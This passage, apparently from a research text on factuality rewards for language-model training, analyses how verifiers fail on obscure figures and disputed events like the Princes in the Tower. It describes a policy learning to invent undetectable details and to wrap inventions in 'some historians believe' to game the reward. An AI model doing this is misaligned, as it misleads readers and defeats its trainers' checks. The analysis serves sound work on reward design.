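Suppose a policy writes about an abbot whose charters survive only in an undigitised archive. A web search finds nothing about his journey to Rome, whether he made it or not. The verifier then treats true and invented details alike, so s equals f, J is zero, and the reward contains no information about which details are true. A precision score counts unsupported claims as errors, so the policy learns to leave out the abbot's life, while Binary RAR lets them pass, so the policy can invent details without penalty. A penalty between these extremes only changes how much the policy writes, because it falls equally on true and false details.

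A trainer could measure the problem before training. Historians could use archival sources to write 100 true statements about minor figures, along with altered copies that are false, and do the same for famous figures. Suppose the verifier flags 90% of the false statements and 10% of the true ones for famous figures, but 85% and 80% for minor figures. J, the difference between the two rates, then falls from 0.8 to 0.05. The trainer could leave the minor figures out of training or add the archival sources to the verifier's evidence.

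Disputed events cause a different problem, because a search may find evidence on both sides. Thomas More wrote that Richard III had his two nephews killed in the Tower of London, but some later writers have blamed Henry VII. The verdict on either claim can depend on which passages the search returns and how the verifier combines them. The method by Yu and colleagues initially rejects a claim if any passage contradicts it, however many support it, although a second reading of all the evidence can reverse the verdict. The initial rule could reject both accusations, while a rule that accepts any claim with one supporting passage could accept both, and the policy could then state either as settled fact.

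"Thomas More wrote that Richard ordered the killings" is easier to check, because a verifier can compare it with More's text without knowing who was guilty. If a reward gives credit for such attribution, as suggested for the rival accounts of shadow theatre, the verifier has to check that the named person made the claim. Otherwise the policy could learn to attach "some historians believe" to its inventions.
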